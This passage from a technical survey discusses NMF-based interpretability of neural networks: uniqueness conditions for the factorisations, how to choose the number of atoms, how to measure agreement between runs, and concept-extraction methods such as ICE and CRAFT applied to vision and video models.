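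Photographs of faces don't satisfy these conditions, since no collection pairs every nose with every mouth. Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 13,232 photographs of 101 × 101 pixels and again got 49 atoms that contain parts of faces. NMF can therefore find recognisable parts when the conditions fail, but other atoms might then fit the data equally well. Whether non-negativity forces a decomposition into parts depends on the data, which is consistent with Ding and colleagues' remark that NMF factors need not be sparse or correspond to parts.

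### Separability and a weaker condition

Donoho and Stodden call the requirement that each part have its own pixel separability. Later papers mostly apply the term to the inputs. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces the idea to remote sensing, where the "pure-pixel assumption" is that every material on the ground fills at least one pixel by itself. For activations, the codes are separable if each atom appears alone in at least one input, and the dictionary is separable if each atom has a neuron that no other atom uses.

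If both conditions hold, the exact NMF is unique. Gillis and Rajkó consider this combination too strong for most datasets, and the condition on the dictionary seems especially doubtful for neural network activations. It requires something close to a single-concept neuron for every atom, and activations are factorised mainly because such neurons are scarce.

Later work relaxed the requirement considerably, as *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) recounts. The rows of *Z* don't have to reach the corners of the non-negative region. They only have to be spread widely enough that their cone contains

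$$\mathcal C = \bigl\{x \ge 0 : x_1 + \dots + x_k \ge \sqrt{k-1}\,\lVert x\rVert\bigr\},$$

a round cone that just touches every face of that region. This is the main part of the sufficiently scattered condition. There is also a technical part, which *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) describes as mild and typically satisfied when the main part is. If the rows of *Z* and the columns of *D* both meet the condition, and *k* equals the rank of *A*, the exact NMF is unique.

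For an example, take three atoms and six inputs. Every input contains two of the atoms, one of them three times as strongly as the other, so the rows of *Z* are the six orderings of (3, 1, 0). Let the columns of *D* follow the same pattern, so that every neuron takes part in two atoms:

$$D = Z^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}3&1&3&1&0&0\\1&3&0&0&3&1\\0&0&1&3&1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad
A = ZD = \begin{pmatrix}10&6&9&3&3&1\\6&10&3&1&9&3\\9&3&10&6&1&3\\3&1&6&10&3&9\\3&9&1&3&10&6\\1&3&3&9&6&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

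Every input combines at least two atoms and every neuron belongs to at least two, but the condition still holds, as it would for any ratio above 2:1. *A* therefore has only one NMF with three atoms. This is a counterexample to Donoho and Stodden's claim that strictly positive data always have many factorisations. Their argument applies when there are as many atoms as neurons. With fewer atoms, a unique factorisation still requires zeros in *Z* and *D*, but not in *A*.

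None of this can certify a factorisation of real activations, because the theorems assume an exact fit and checking the sufficiently scattered condition is NP-hard in general. The theorems do suggest that data are favourable when each input contains few atoms and the combinations vary. Gillis and Rajkó add that some atoms can be uniquely determined when others aren't, and provide an algorithm to look for them in an exact NMF. It therefore makes sense to judge atoms individually rather than accept or reject a whole dictionary.

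### Why Semi-NMF needs an extra term

The construction that gave Semi-NMF nearly the same error as the SVD works for any factorisation. Gillis and Kumar prove that if *A* = *BC*, where *B* has *k* columns and both matrices may have any signs, then *A* also has an exact Semi-NMF with *k* + 1 atoms:

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} C \\ -\mathbf 1^{\top}C\end{pmatrix},\qquad
Z = \begin{pmatrix} B & \mathbf 0\end{pmatrix} + m\,\mathbf 1^{\top},\qquad
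m_i = \max\bigl(0,\ \max_j(-B_{ij})\bigr).$$

Here **1** is a column of ones, and *m<sub>i</sub>* is just large enough to make every code of input *i* non-negative. As before, the atoms sum to zero, so *ZD* = *BC*.

Their example is a 2 × 3 matrix with data in columns. With inputs as rows, it becomes

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

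The ordinary factorisation has the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and gives the third input the codes (−1, −1). The construction adds the atom (−1, −1) and raises the third input's codes by 1, which turns them into (0, 0, 1). Two atoms can't reproduce all three inputs with non-negative codes, because the inputs point in directions all around the origin and the cone of two atoms covers less than half of the plane. Gillis and Kumar expect that the extra atom is usually necessary when there are many more inputs than dimensions, unless all the data lie on one side of a plane.

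If a hundred SVD directions describe a layer well, one can rotate them at random and still get a Semi-NMF with 101 atoms that fits exactly as well. There is no reason to expect randomly rotated directions to be concepts, so non-negative codes alone can't make the atoms meaningful.

Gillis and Kumar suggest requiring sparse codes. One could also prefer the narrowest cone that still contains the data, which in the two-neuron example would select the same atoms as Convex-NMF. Fu and colleagues note that many identifiability results for NMF extend to dictionaries with mixed signs. This doesn't contradict the theorem above, because such results need a further condition or selection rule.

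### A guarantee under squared penalties

Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, prove what they believe to be the first condition for a form of semi-non-negative factorisation that is both necessary and sufficient. Their setting is an autoencoder with non-negative hidden activities, which play the part of the codes. Suppose the activations are *A* = *SD*₀, where *S* holds the true amounts of each concept, which they call sources, and *D*₀ the true directions. With *E* for the encoder's weights and *b* and *c* for constant offsets, the problem is

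$$\min\ \tfrac1n\lVert Z\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\bigl(\lVert E\rVert_F^2 + \lVert D\rVert_F^2\bigr)
\quad\text{with}\quad Z = AE + \mathbf 1 b \ge 0,\quad A = ZD + \mathbf 1 c .$$

The reconstruction must be exact, so the penalties only determine which exact solution is best. The sources are "tightly scattered" if and only if, in the best solution, each column of *Z* follows at most one source, up to scale and offset, and every source has at least one column that follows it.

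This condition can be described geometrically by treating each input as a point whose coordinates are the amounts of the sources, measured from their averages. The convex hull of the points must contain a certain ellipsoid and touch it only along the axes. The ellipsoid's shape depends on the minimum of each source, the correlations between sources and the overlap between their directions. If the sources are uncorrelated and their directions are at right angles, its half-axes are the distances from each source's average to its nearer extreme. Two independent concepts that are each either present or absent meet the condition, because their four combinations form a rectangle around the ellipse. If the points don't fill enough of the rectangle, the best solution mixes the concepts. Overlap between the sources' directions can cause this mixing or prevent it.

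The proof rewrites the problem in terms of the inner products between inputs' codes. In that form the problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global optimum. The convex form doesn't give a practical algorithm, because even testing whether a matrix of inner products could come from non-negative codes is NP-hard.

The theorem does not cover the Semi-NMF of Ding and colleagues, which has no penalties, offsets or encoder. It also assumes fewer sources than neurons, with linearly independent directions, which excludes superposition. Still, it suggests that squared penalties on the codes and the dictionary are worth trying, since they can make a solution identifiable without explicitly requiring sparsity. An appendix extends the analysis to imperfect reconstruction.

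Dorrell and colleagues also give a condition under which the only rotations that keep a given set of codes non-negative are reorderings. Lu and colleagues found that different NMF solvers usually agree up to a rotation. If the codes are spread widely enough to meet the condition, solvers that agree in this way also find the same atoms, though possibly in a different order.

### Choosing *k*

The best attainable error on the training data can't rise as *k* grows, so we can't choose *k* by minimising it. A better test is to hold out some inputs, fit the dictionary to the rest, and solve for the held-out inputs' codes with the atoms fixed. This exposes atoms that only suit the training data. But the held-out error also tends to keep falling as *k* grows, because each held-out input's code has *k* coefficients fitted to that input. Semi-NMF with one more atom than there are neurons can reconstruct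 any input perfectly.

Hiding some of the neurons as well makes the test stricter. For a held-out input *a*, fit the codes to the visible neurons *V* and use them to predict the hidden ones *H*:

$$\hat z = \arg\min_{z\ge0}\lVert a_V - zD_V\rVert^2,\qquad \text{error} = \lVert a_H - \hat z D_H\rVert^2 .$$

If an atom contains neurons 1 and 2 in equal amounts, and neuron 1 has an activation of 4 that no other atom explains, the predicted activation of the hidden neuron 2 is also 4. Adding an atom reduces the prediction error only if the atom captures neurons that activate together. With too many atoms, the codes can fit the visible neurons in ways that predict the hidden ones badly, so the error usually falls and then rises as atoms are added. The test set should consist of whole images or documents rather than single rows, because neighbouring patches and tokens resemble each other and would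 make the test too easy.

Under superposition, there may be no true value of *k*, only values that give coarser or finer descriptions. The thesis *Evaluating and Interpreting Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Non-negative Matrix Factorization* studies the smallest *k* that allows an exact NMF, called the non-negative rank, and uses it to measure how much a network has memorised. The non-negative rank is less useful for choosing a dictionary, because an exact fit needs atoms for every small irregularity in the data.

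One can fit a range of values such as 10, 20, 50 and 100, and drop those whose held-out error is clearly worse. Among the rest, the largest *k* at which independent runs still agree is a reasonable choice. Agreement can't be the only criterion because it favours very small dictionaries. With *k* = 1, for example, NMF finds nearly the same atom in every run. The last step is to inspect the atoms at two or three neighbouring values of *k*. This usually means looking at the inputs with the largest codes, but a sample with middling codes is also useful, because an atom whose top inputs share a clear theme can respond to many unrelated things at lower codes.

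### Measuring agreement between runs

Two runs return their atoms in different orders, so comparing them requires a matching. Stability is the average cosine similarity under the best one-to-one matching π:

$$\text{stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\ \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\bigl(d_j,\ d'_{\pi(j)}\bigr).$$

Trying all *k*! matchings is hopeless even for twenty atoms, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a time that grows roughly with *k*³. Suppose the similarities between two runs with three atoms are as follows:

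| | Run 2, atom a | Run 2, atom b | Run 2, atom c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, atom 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Run 1, atom 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Run 1, atom 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The best one-to-one matching is 1 with b and 2 with a, which gives an average similarity of 0.77. Pairing the most similar atoms first matches 1 with a, which leaves 2 with b and lowers the average to 0.60. If each atom in run 1 takes its nearest neighbour, the average is 0.80, but atom a is counted twice and atom b is left out. Cosine similarity rightly ignores the length of the atoms, but its sign matters. Reversing an atom would make its codes negative, so a similarity of −0.9 is a disagreement, although in PCA it would be a match.

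The runs need different random starts, because an SVD start involves no randomness and repeating it gives a stability of 1 whatever the data. The runs also need to have converged. Lu and colleagues ran NMF solvers, sometimes for days, and counted the atoms that matched those of their own method. The atoms agreed one to one only when the solvers had reached the same error, and even a small remaining gap greatly reduced the number of matches. In four of more than 400 settings, solvers settled in different minima. *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Friedrich, 2019) warns that the change in error per step can become tiny before a run reaches a minimum. It instead gives a stopping rule based on the gradient, counting only the changes that the constraints allow.

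Ding and colleagues report that NMF runs from different random starts gave very similar factors, and identical clusters when they assigned each input to one cluster. This is encouraging, but identical clusters are weak evidence that the atoms are stable, because an atom can change quite a lot without changing which atom has the largest code for any input.

A stability score also needs a chance baseline, especially for NMF. Two long vectors of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 because neither has negative entries. Shuffling each column of *A* separately keeps each neuron's own activations but destroys the relations between neurons. A suitable baseline is the score from factorising two such shuffled copies with the same *k* and matching their atoms. If the real runs score 0.90 and the shuffled ones 0.75, the real runs are 60% of the way from chance to perfect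 agreement (0.15 out of 0.25).

Changing the random start tests only whether the atoms depend on the algorithm's initialisation. To test whether they depend on the particular inputs, one can split the images or documents into two halves, factorise each half, and match the atoms again. An atom that depends on a few unusual inputs can recur from every random start but fail to match between the halves. Repeating the test with different splits shows how often each atom recurs. An atom that recurs in nine splits out of ten deserves more trust than one that recurs in three, even if the average recurrence rate over the whole dictionary is high.

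Agreement between runs does not prove that the atoms are concepts. PCA gives the same directions every time if the variances are distinct, but many of them are not interpretable. Low agreement is more conclusive because it shows that the data and the constraints did not determine the atoms.

### Merged, split and duplicate atoms

Poor matches often have a recognisable cause, which shows up in the atoms, in the codes, or when *k* changes.

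| Problem | Atoms | Codes | With a different *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged: one atom covers two concepts | a mixture of two directions | large on two unlike groups of inputs, or only where both concepts occur | separates into two atoms at a larger *k* |
| Split: two atoms share one concept | similar but distinct | large on different examples of the same thing | becomes one atom at a smaller *k* |
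| Duplicate: two atoms are nearly the same | cosine similarity close to 1 | only their sum is well determined | one copy often disappears at a smaller *k* |

To check for a merger, one can approximate the suspect atom by a non-negative combination of atoms from a run with a larger *k*. If two of these atoms get substantial weights and together reproduce the suspect atom well, the run with the smaller *k* has probably merged them. Whether this is an error depends on the purpose. For example, a researcher may want a single atom for days of the week, even though it merges seven narrower concepts.

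The stability score is misleadingly low when one run splits an atom that another run keeps whole. If one run has a single atom for dogs and another has separate atoms for dogs' faces and dogs' bodies, only one of the two can be matched with the dog atom, and the other must be matched with an unrelated atom. This lowers the score even though both runs found dogs and differ only in detail.

Duplicate atoms affect the codes more than the dictionary. If two atoms both equal *d*, their contribution to an input is (*z*₁ + *z*₂)*d*, and any division of the total between them fits equally well. One run may assign all of it to the first atom and another may divide it evenly, so neither code is meaningful by itself. After scaling the two atoms to the same length, one can add their codes and keep a single atom. In Semi-NMF, pairs with a cosine similarity close to −1 are also worth looking for, because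 they largely cancel each other.

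## Extracting and testing concepts in vision networks

Even an atom that recurs in every run is only a list of channel weights. Researchers look at the image regions where its codes are large to find out what it represents, then change its codes and observe the output to find out whether the network uses it. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) divides concept methods into the same two phases, extraction and importance estimation.

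### From codes to heat maps

When the image classifier VGG-19 processes five photographs of a gymnast, each 224 × 224 pixels, its deepest convolutional layer produces 512 channels on a 14 × 14 grid for each photograph. *A* therefore has 5 × 196 = 980 rows, one per grid position in each photograph, and 512 columns. With *k* = 3, NMF returns three atoms of 512 weights each and a 980 × 3 table of codes. The first column gives the amount of the first atom at every position. Cutting this column into five blocks of 196 and arranging each block as a 14 × 14 grid produces five heat maps, one per photograph, which can be enlarged and laid over the pictures.

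If the maps are bright on the legs in all five photographs, "legs" is a reasonable first guess at the concept. One can then solve for the codes of new pictures and look at the regions where the codes are largest. Another option is feature visualisation, which optimises an artificial image until its activations point along the atom. This avoids relying on the available photographs, in which two things may always occur together.

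The maps look more precise than they are. Each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, but an activation in this layer can depend on a region 252 pixels wide, wider than the whole picture. A bright cell over a leg may therefore partly reflect the beam below it. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026), which ties each atom to a phrase such as "pointy ears", rescales every map to run from 0 to 1. Doing this separately for each picture can also mislead, because even a picture with hardly any of the concept gets a bright spot. Comparing pictures therefore requires a common scale.

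### Neuron groups in a single picture

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) used NMF in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* to summarise layers of the image classifier GoogLeNet, which have too many neurons to inspect one by one. They factorised the activations of one picture at a time into a few groups of neurons and displayed each group with feature visualisation. They estimated each group's effect on a class score by multiplying the group's activations by the gradient of the score.

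In their experience, NMF groups seemed more independent and more meaningful than groups found without the non-negativity constraint, although they represented the activations less efficiently. They didn't measure this. They also thought that reusing the groups from one picture on another would not be effective, so an "ear" group in one picture may have no counterpart in the next.

Olah and colleagues also point out that which matrix to factorise depends on the question. Factorising the activations shows what the network detects, factorising the gradients shows what would change its output, and factorising the attributions (estimates of how much each activation contributed) shows what caused the current output. Most later work factorises the activations and has to measure each factor's importance separately.

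### Splitting a body into parts

Deep Feature Factorization, the method of Collins and colleagues, factorises several pictures together, so they share their atoms. They applied it to sets of 5 to 41 photographs and compared the heat maps with hand-drawn outlines. The score is the overlap, the area that map and outline share divided by the area that either covers. For the gymnast, the atoms changed with *k* as follows:

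| *k* | Regions matched to each atom, with overlap in per cent |
|---|---|
| 1 | whole gymnast 43 |
| 2 | torso and waist 35; arms, legs and head 20 |
| 3 | torso and waist 38; arms and head 22; legs 33 |
| 4 | torso and waist 40; torso, arms and head 33; legs 37; background 14 |

The background atom at *k* = 4 is the beam. At *k* = 3, the legs have their own atom even though the gymnast's pose differs between photographs. Collins and colleagues conclude that the activations form a hierarchy, in which the body cluster contains a limb cluster that divides into arms and legs.

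Collins and colleagues assigned regions to an atom after seeing the result, whenever the atom's map covered more than half of the region, which tends to raise the scores. But they also counted the brightest quarter of all positions as the atom's area, which lowers the scores of small parts. A part that fills 5% of the positions can score at most 5/25, or 20%, even if the heat map is perfect. A low score for a small part is therefore weak evidence against the atom.

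On larger collections of cows and horses, they set *k* to 3 and named the atoms after looking at five of about 140 images. The comparison is with a model trained specifically to segment these parts:

| Overlap in per cent | Cow head | Cow neck and torso | Cow legs | Horse head | Horse neck and torso | Horse legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 40.5 | 59.5 | 21.6 | 28.9 | 54.8 | 28.9 |
| Supervised model | 41.6 | 61.0 | 31.0 | 47.2 | 66.7 | 38.2 |

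NMF nearly matches the supervised model on the cow's head and body but does clearly worse elsewhere. This is still impressive, because NMF used no part labels and the classifier had learned only from whole-image labels. But the overlap was distinctly lower for ResNet-101 than for the VGG networks.

### Presence and importance

A heat map shows where an atom is present in the activations, but not whether the atom affects the classification. A network can represent the grass in pictures of cows without using it to recognise the cow.

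Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2021), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, the paper that introduced ICE, chose a layer where the difference is easy to calculate. In many image classifiers, the last feature map is averaged over positions and then multiplied by a vector of weights *w* for each class. Writing *z̄* for the average row of *Z* and *r̄* for the average row of the error *A* − *ZD*, the score of a class is

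$$\text{score} = \bar z\,(Dw) + \bar r\,w + b .$$

Each entry of *Dw* is the importance of one atom. These importances are the same for every picture, and multiplying an atom's importance by its average code gives the atom's contribution to the score.

For example, the three rows of the matrix from the first section could represent three positions in one picture. The atoms, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each have an average code of 2, so they are equally present. If the class weights are (0.6, 0.4, 0.1) and *b* is zero, the importances are 1 and 0.1, and the contributions are 2 and 0.2. Removing the first atom lowers the score from 2.2 to 0.2, while removing the second lowers it only to 2. The reconstruction error happens to average zero over the three positions, so the score is exact although R² is only 0.85.

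When the activations come from an earlier layer, the rest of the network isn't linear, so an atom's effect can differ from picture to picture. One can still set the atom's codes to zero and run the remaining layers on the reconstruction. The result should be compared with the output for the full reconstruction *ZD*, because a comparison with the output for the original activations would mix the effect of removing the atom with the effect of the reconstruction error. The altered activations may still be unlike any that a real picture produces, so the test measures the network's dependence on a direction, which is not quite the same as its response to a scene without the object.

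### What ICE found about NMF, PCA and K-means

Zhang and colleagues factorised the activations for each class separately, using 5 to 50 atoms per class, for 1,000 ImageNet classes and 200 bird species. They measured fidelity by replacing the activations with their reconstruction and checking how closely the network's predictions matched the originals. PCA was the most faithful and K-means the least. NMF was close to PCA, but the gap widened as the number of atoms grew. With 30 or more atoms per class, classifying from the PCA or NMF reconstruction lowered accuracy by 2 to 5%.

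They also tested whether people could recognise the concepts. Each of 157 participants worked with one network and one method. They saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose which of five rows of example images showed the same concept, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Network and data | NMF | K-means | PCA | *p*-value, NMF against K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% | 0.053 |
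| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% | 0.006 |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% | 0.558 |

NMF's advantage over PCA is large and statistically significant in all three rows, but its advantage over K-means is significant only in the second. With about 17 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Fidelity is a stronger reason than recognisability to prefer NMF to K-means.

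The participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. In the first row, people who saw PCA directions were right 37.8% of the time and reported 78.3% confidence, while those who saw NMF atoms were right 74.4% and reported 77.7%. A researcher who finds an atom's meaning obvious should probably have someone else try to match it to new pictures.

The test also favoured clear examples. The target pictures came from the 10% with the highest scores for the concept, and the candidates were the five most important of ten concepts. The test therefore measured how recognisable an atom is at its strongest, but not whether its meaning stays the same at intermediate codes.

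### Crops and earlier layers

Two years later, *CRAFT*, by Fel, Picard and colleagues, used crops instead of positions. For each class, the method collects the images the network assigns to it, including misclassified ones, cuts them into crops and enlarges each crop to the network's normal input size. It then runs the crops through the network, averages each feature map over positions, and factorises the resulting table, which has one row per crop. Because each crop goes through the network separately, its activations can't depend on the rest of the photograph, as those of a heat-map cell can.

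They criticise ICE for working at single positions, which they say makes grass at the top of an image a different concept from grass at the bottom. This seems overstated. NMF does not use the order of the rows, and a convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere, so the two patches of grass should have similar activations unless their surroundings differ.

CRAFT's recursive step splits atoms that mix several concepts. Late layers tend to merge everything that belongs to a class, so an atom there may cover concepts that an earlier layer still separates. Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops with the largest codes for the unclear atom and factorise their activations in an earlier layer. The new atoms are sub-concepts of the old one. Olah and colleagues had also wanted the groups in earlier layers to combine naturally into those of later layers, but tried to do this by changing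 the matrix they factorised.

To test the sub-concepts, Fel and colleagues asked people to find the odd one out among five crops, four from one concept and one from another concept of the same class. Machine learning experts succeeded 70.2% of the time for concepts and 74.8% for sub-concepts, a difference that could be chance (*p* = 0.18). Other participants succeeded 61.1% and 67.0% of the time (*p* = 0.043). When asked to match a crop to either its sub-concept or the parent concept, about 75% of people chose the sub-concept. But people might prefer any narrower selection of similar crops to a broader one, which weakens this evidence. Comparing the sub-concepts with equally small clusters from the original layer would show whether going back a layer matters.

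### Importance when concepts interact

In a non-linear network, the effect of one concept can depend on the others. CRAFT therefore varies all the codes together. It multiplies each code by an independent random number *m<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1, reconstructs the activations, and runs the rest of the network *h*. The total Sobol index of concept *i* is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb E_{m_{\sim i}}\!\left[\operatorname{Var}_{m_i}\, h\bigl((z\odot m)D\bigr)\right]}{\operatorname{Var}\, h\bigl((z\odot m)D\bigr)} .$$

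The numerator is the variance of the output when only *m<sub>i</sub>* changes, averaged over the settings of the other multipliers. The denominator is the variance of the output when all the multipliers change together.

Suppose two concepts both have a code of 1, and the class score equals the larger of the two codes. Removing either concept leaves the score at 1, so a test that removes one at a time would find both unimportant. Removing both lowers the score to 0. The total Sobol index is 0.6 for each, since the random multipliers often shrink one code enough for the other to matter. (The indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.)

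The index exaggerates differences between contributions because variance depends on the square of the contribution. In the linear example above, contributions of 2 and 0.2 give indices of 0.99 and 0.01. Squaring also removes the sign, so a concept that lowers the class score gets the same index as one that raises it by the same amount. Telling them apart requires a separate removal test.

To check the ranking, Fel and colleagues deleted concepts from the reconstruction in order of importance. On more than 100,000 images, the class score fell faster when they ranked concepts by Sobol indices than by TCAV, an earlier measure based on the gradient of the score along each concept. The score also rose faster when they added concepts back in order of importance. The same advantage appeared when they extracted the directions with PCA. These results support the importance measure, but they don't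 show that the concepts are meaningful to people.

### Tracing an averaged code back to the pixels

Averaging over each crop discards location, so CRAFT can't reshape its codes into heat maps. Instead, it computes how a concept's code would change if each pixel changed. Because the code is the solution of an optimisation problem, Fel and colleagues use implicit differentiation, which differentiates the conditions that the solution satisfies instead of the steps that led to it.

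With the dictionary fixed, the result is simple. Let *D<sub>P</sub>* contain only the atoms with positive codes. A small change in the activations normally leaves the zero codes at zero, and the positive ones follow

$$z_P = a\,D_P^{\top}\bigl(D_P D_P^{\top}\bigr)^{-1}.$$

With the atoms (2, 1) and (1, 2), both codes for the activation (3, 3) are 1, and the first code changes by ⅔ per unit of neuron 1 and by −⅓ per unit of neuron 2. For (3, 1), the second code is zero and the first code changes by 0.4 and 0.2 respectively, so neuron 2 raises the first code instead of lowering it. The pseudo-inverse of the whole dictionary would give ⅔ and −⅓ in both cases because it ignores the non-negativity constraint.

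Standard backpropagation then carries these derivatives to the pixels. One can also cover parts of the image and recompute the codes, which requires no derivatives.

### Whether the explanations helped people

Fel and colleagues measured usefulness by how well people could predict a classifier's output on new pictures after studying explanations for other pictures. The score divides their accuracy by the accuracy of people who studied the same pictures without explanations, so a score of 1 means the explanations gave no benefit.

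| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary heat map | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE (clusters of image segments) | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and heat maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

In the husky task, participants had to discover a bias in the classifier. Those with CRAFT predicted the classifier's output correctly about 94% of the time, compared with 62% for those without explanations. In the leaf task, CRAFT beat the best ordinary heat maps by only 0.02, which is weak evidence of an advantage with 32 participants in the CRAFT group.

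On the foxes, no method helped, and the CRAFT group did worse than the group without explanations (52% against 60%). The task involved complicated failures in telling two similar animals apart. One possible reason is that CRAFT factorises each class separately, so its atoms describe what pictures of a class have in common, while the classifier's decision depends on what distinguishes the two classes.

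### Building importance into the factorisation

Some newer methods link concepts to predictions directly instead of measuring importance after the factorisation. *FACE* (2025) argues that plain NMF concepts can look meaningful and still miss what the classifier relies on. This can happen because a weakly active channel adds little to the squared error, even if the classifier gives it a large weight. *FACE* therefore adds a term to the objective that keeps predictions on the reconstruction close to those on the original activations. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) instead freezes CRAFT-style atoms and trains a new classifier on a graph whose nodes are these concepts. The new classifier's predictions depend on the concepts by design, but they don't explain the original network.

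In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) estimate how much each position contributes to the class score, set negative contributions to zero and multiply the activations by the resulting values. They then run NMF with six atoms per class and find the image crop whose activations most closely match each atom. They stack the six crops into one picture and check whether the network assigns it to the class. This tests whether the concepts together are enough to produce the classification, unlike removing a concept, which tests whether the classification depends on it.

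For the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, the test succeeded for 94.1% of ImageNet classes. Crops from basketball pictures might identify basketball whatever the atoms contain, so a stricter version uses only crops from images that the network assigns to other classes. It succeeded for 71.0% of classes. For basketball, the crops came from pictures classified as a balloon, a racket, a volleyball (twice), a wooden spoon and a rugby ball. In an earlier layer, the two success rates were 56.3% and 30.0%.

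Similar classes were hard to tell apart here too. The six crops for the Alaskan malamute produced a probability of 0.14 for that breed and 0.37 for the Eskimo dog. When Herdt and Otero Baguer weighted the activations by the activations' ability to separate malamutes from Siberian huskies, the malamute's probability rose to 0.50. This fits the explanation suggested above for the foxes, though one example can't establish it.

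### Convex-NMF in video transformers

In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, Matthew Kowal and colleagues divide each video into about 12 tubelets by clustering the model's own features. Each row of the matrix is the average of the features inside one tubelet. They use 30 videos, so each factorisation has only a few hundred rows and Convex-NMF's memory use is not a problem. They factorise every attention head separately, using its keys, the vectors that determine which tokens attend to each other. Keys are linear projections, so they include both positive and negative values whatever activation function the model uses.

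The equation in the paper doesn't match the definition of Convex-NMF. The paper puts tubelets in the rows of *A* and writes *A* ≈ *AGC*, where *G* and *C* are non-negative and the rows of *C* are the concepts. The product *AG* mixes channels, not tubelets. Its entries, which serve as the codes, can be negative, but the concepts can't have negative entries. Convex-NMF requires *A* ≈ *ZWA*, where the codes *Z* are non-negative and the concepts *WA* are mixtures of tubelets. The printed sum-to-one condition is also wrong, because it applies to the rows of *G* although the mixing weights are in its columns. The equation was probably copied from Ding and colleagues, who put data in columns, without being transposed. Implementing it as printed would lose the link between concepts and real tubelets.

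Importance is harder to measure in transformers because several heads can do the same job, so removing one concept hardly changes the output. Kowal and colleagues mask large random sets of concepts across all layers and heads, repeat this 4,000 or 8,000 times, and score each concept by the average performance loss over the runs that masked it. This handles redundancy much as the Sobol index does. However, the mask zeroes everything in the concept's tubelets, so it removes more than the atom itself.

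These scores can be tested by adding them up for each head and removing the heads with the lowest totals. On six action classes that involve spilling, removing the least important third of the heads raised VideoMAE's accuracy from 37.1% to 41.4% and cut computation by a third. The heads were ranked on training videos and accuracy was measured on others, so the gain isn't just overfitting, but the removed heads may matter for other actions.

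They also compared concepts in TCOW, a model that tracks hidden objects, with the true outlines. The best-matching concepts overlapped containers by 73.8%, compared with 78.2% for the model's trained output and 43.3% for concepts from random crops. For the tracked object, the overlap was only 19.2%, compared with 36.8% for the trained output. They used the true outlines to select these concepts, so the figures show that matching concepts exist, but not that a person would pick them out unaided. They varied the tubelets and the importance measure but not the factorisation, so their results don't show whether Convex-NMF worked better than Semi-NMF would have.

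### Comparing image transformers by their concepts

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) uses CRAFT-style crops to find concepts that one model has and another lacks. It applies NMF to ResNets and Semi-NMF to vision transformers, including DINO and MAE, with ten atoms per class. It then uses sparse linear regression to predict each atom's codes from the other model's activations. A low correlation between predicted and actual codes means that a linear map can't recover the concept from the other model's activations.

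They tested the method on a concept they controlled, a pink square added to some of the bird photographs used to train two small ResNets. For one network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of one species, the common eider. For the other, it appeared on half of all pictures and carried no information about the species. NMF found an atom for the square in the first network, and the atom's codes had a correlation of about zero with those predicted from the second network's activations. Two other concepts were similar in both networks. Few studies in this area have a known answer to check against, but a pink square is much easier to separate from a photograph than a beak or a wing.

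On real classes, ResNet50 had an atom for hands lifting a barbell that a regression from a small vision transformer couldn't predict. The regression overestimated the atom's codes on pictures of weights and gym equipment and underestimated them on pictures with people.

Kondapaneni and colleagues also measured whether such differences affect the class scores. They replaced one atom's codes with the other model's predictions and ran the classifier on the result. Even badly predicted codes left the scores unchanged when the atom had low importance, but for important atoms the scores changed more as the predictions got worse. They also warn that two concepts can share the same top images but have unrelated codes on all the others, so similar galleries of examples don't show that the concepts are the same.

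### Parts, textures, backgrounds and whole objects

Many of these atoms correspond to parts of objects. For the dog breed English springer, CRAFT found eyes, noses and fluffy ears, and for churches it found vaults, crosses and stained glass. Other atoms divide objects in unexpected places. On motorbikes with *k* = 3, Collins and colleagues obtained one atom for the tops of wheels and another for the bottoms, a distinction that the part labels didn't include.

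Atoms are most likely to match whole objects when *k* is small. Using a single atom, Collins and colleagues drew a box around the largest bright region and counted how often it matched the object shared by a set of photographs. The box matched in 79% of cat pictures and 67% of dog pictures, but only 10% for bottles and 4% for chairs. The average over 20 classes was 43%. Whole objects can also appear at larger *k* if they occur in only some of the pictures. With four atoms, one of the atoms for the motorbike photographs marked people, who appear in 60% of them.

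Background concepts are common at any *k*, because backgrounds fill many positions and recur across pictures. CRAFT's concepts for the chain saw class include vegetation, jeans and tree trunks as well as the engine and the blade. The classifier may really use the background, so such an atom isn't necessarily a failure of the factorisation. When a ResNet50 classified a picture of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel, the two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants. Fel and colleagues explain that dirt is common in pictures of shovels, and that people who clear snow with a shovel typically wear ski pants. In the video models, some of the most important concepts in early layers are fixed regions of the frame rather than objects.

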